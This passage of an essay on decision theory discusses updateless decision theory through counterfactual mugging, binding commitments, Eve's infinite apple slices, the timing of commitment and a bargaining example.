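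This procedure gives 2/3 for the driver, coordinates the copies, and takes only the full box. Its most disputed result comes from "counterfactual mugging", a puzzle Vladimir Nesov published the same year. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

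Before the toss, a strategy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950,

and a strategy of refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent pays. But by now the agent knows that the coin has landed tails. Paying leaves it $100 poorer, there will be no second toss, and the $10,000 was never going to arrive in the world where it finds itself.

The woman with the transparent boxes was at least about to collect a million. Here the person who pays ends up worse off than the person who refuses, as Kavka's character would by drinking the toxin after the money had arrived. Drescher's relation does not clearly help either. If the agent refused, the predictor would have paid nothing on heads, but the coin did not land heads.

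McClennen's resolute chooser would also pay if she had resolved to do so before the toss. The updateless agent pays even if it learned of the game only after the coin had landed. It has no earlier decision to honour, but it does what it would have decided if it had considered the question beforehand.

A defender of paying can say that the agent values the outcomes on both heads and tails, weighting each by its probability before the coin was tossed. Paying is then like giving up $100 so that a friend in another city receives $10,000. This makes sense of the payment, but only for an agent with such values. Someone who wants money in the world as it is will reply that the heads outcome, unlike the friend, does not exist.

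### If you would have signed, should you pay?

Nearly everyone agrees that the agent should sign a binding contract before the toss if it has the chance. Defenders of updateless decision theory see this as a point in their favour. An agent that assesses acts at each node will want to bind itself, or rebuild itself as a different kind of agent, whenever it foresees such a game. The defenders find it odd that following a theory of rational choice would lead an agent to replace that theory.

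*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) gives a reason to resist this argument. In one puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one after another. She likes apple, so each slice makes her a little better off. She may stay in Eden if she eats only finitely many slices, but God will expel her if she eats infinitely many. Eating one more slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So whatever she does about the other slices, she does better to accept each one when it is offered, but if she accepts them all, God will expel her.

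If Eve can bind herself beforehand, she can avoid this by committing to a large finite number of slices. Arntzenius and his colleagues hold that if she can't, she may be perfectly rational at every step and still end in ruin. They consider the ability to bind oneself valuable, and lacking it a misfortune rather than a failure of reason.

In the mugging, this means that the contract is worth signing because it changes what the agent will do later, and that an agent without a contract has no such reason to pay. A defender of strategies can answer that the updateless agent has the power Eve lacks, without needing ropes or contracts. The answer is fair, but like Gauthier's defence of his farmer, it shows only that it is beneficial to be such an agent. Assessing whole strategies also doesn't settle how many slices Eve should eat, because no number is best. Eating a million is better than eating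 a thousand, and eating more than a million would be better still.

### How early should the agent decide?

Updateless decision theory must also specify which beliefs count as the agent's starting point. For a coin this seems easy, since everyone gives heads a probability of one half before the toss. Suppose the predictor instead uses the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π, and pays if it is odd. That digit is fixed, and an agent that could calculate quickly enough would have known it all along. The strategy of paying is worth $4,950 only if the agent judges it using the beliefs of an earlier self that hadn't done the calculation.

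Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this is part of a general trade-off. An agent that decides early gets the benefits of commitment but has poor information. If it waits, it learns more, but others can exploit the fact that it will respond to what it learns. Updatelessness doesn't remove the trade-off, because someone still has to choose how much the agent should know when it settles on a strategy. Soto also doubted that updateless agents would avoid damaging conflicts with one another.

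Two people dividing $100 illustrate the doubt. Each expects the other to give way, so each adopts at the outset the strategy of demanding $80 and refusing anything less. Each strategy may be the best one given what that person expects. When they meet, neither revises it on learning what the other has done, and both get nothing. Someone who had waited to see the other's demand could have accepted the remaining $20, though others demand $80 from people known to wait.

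A defender can reply that a good strategy already covers what to do with new information. The woman's strategy for Saturday included looking out of the window, and the bargainer's strategy could be to find out what the other person will do and then decide. This reply works well for the weather, but it is weaker when an agent can't list in advance everything it may learn, as with facts of mathematics, or when other people respond to its readiness to learn. In those cases the agent has to decide early, with whatever beliefs it has, which discoveries it will allow to influence it.

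The discussion that followed also questioned the standard for comparing these theories. One proposal was to call a theory stable if an agent that follows it never acts differently from a resolute version of itself, and so never needs to make commitments. A critic objected that this begs the question, because people who assess acts don't see why a rational agent should be able to do without commitments.

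### If the prize on heads shrinks

Those who assess acts and those who assess strategies both expect an agent to use means-end reasoning, but they disagree about where in the tree it should do this and what it should hold fixed. The agent that pays on tails resembles one following reactive rules, because it does what its table of responses prescribes although it can see that the payment will do it no good. But a strategy in this sense is a table that the agent selects to serve an aim, by means-end reasoning with a model that includes the predictor as well as the coin.

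The devaluation test works here too. Suppose the agent learns that the prize on heads was only ever $50. Paying now has an expected value of ½ × 50 − ½ × 100 = −$25, so an updateless agent that works out its strategy when the predictor asks will refuse. A machine built with the rule "when asked for $100, pay" will still pay. With the original prize of $10,000, both would pay on tails, and the predictor would reward both on heads, since the reward depends only on whether they would pay.
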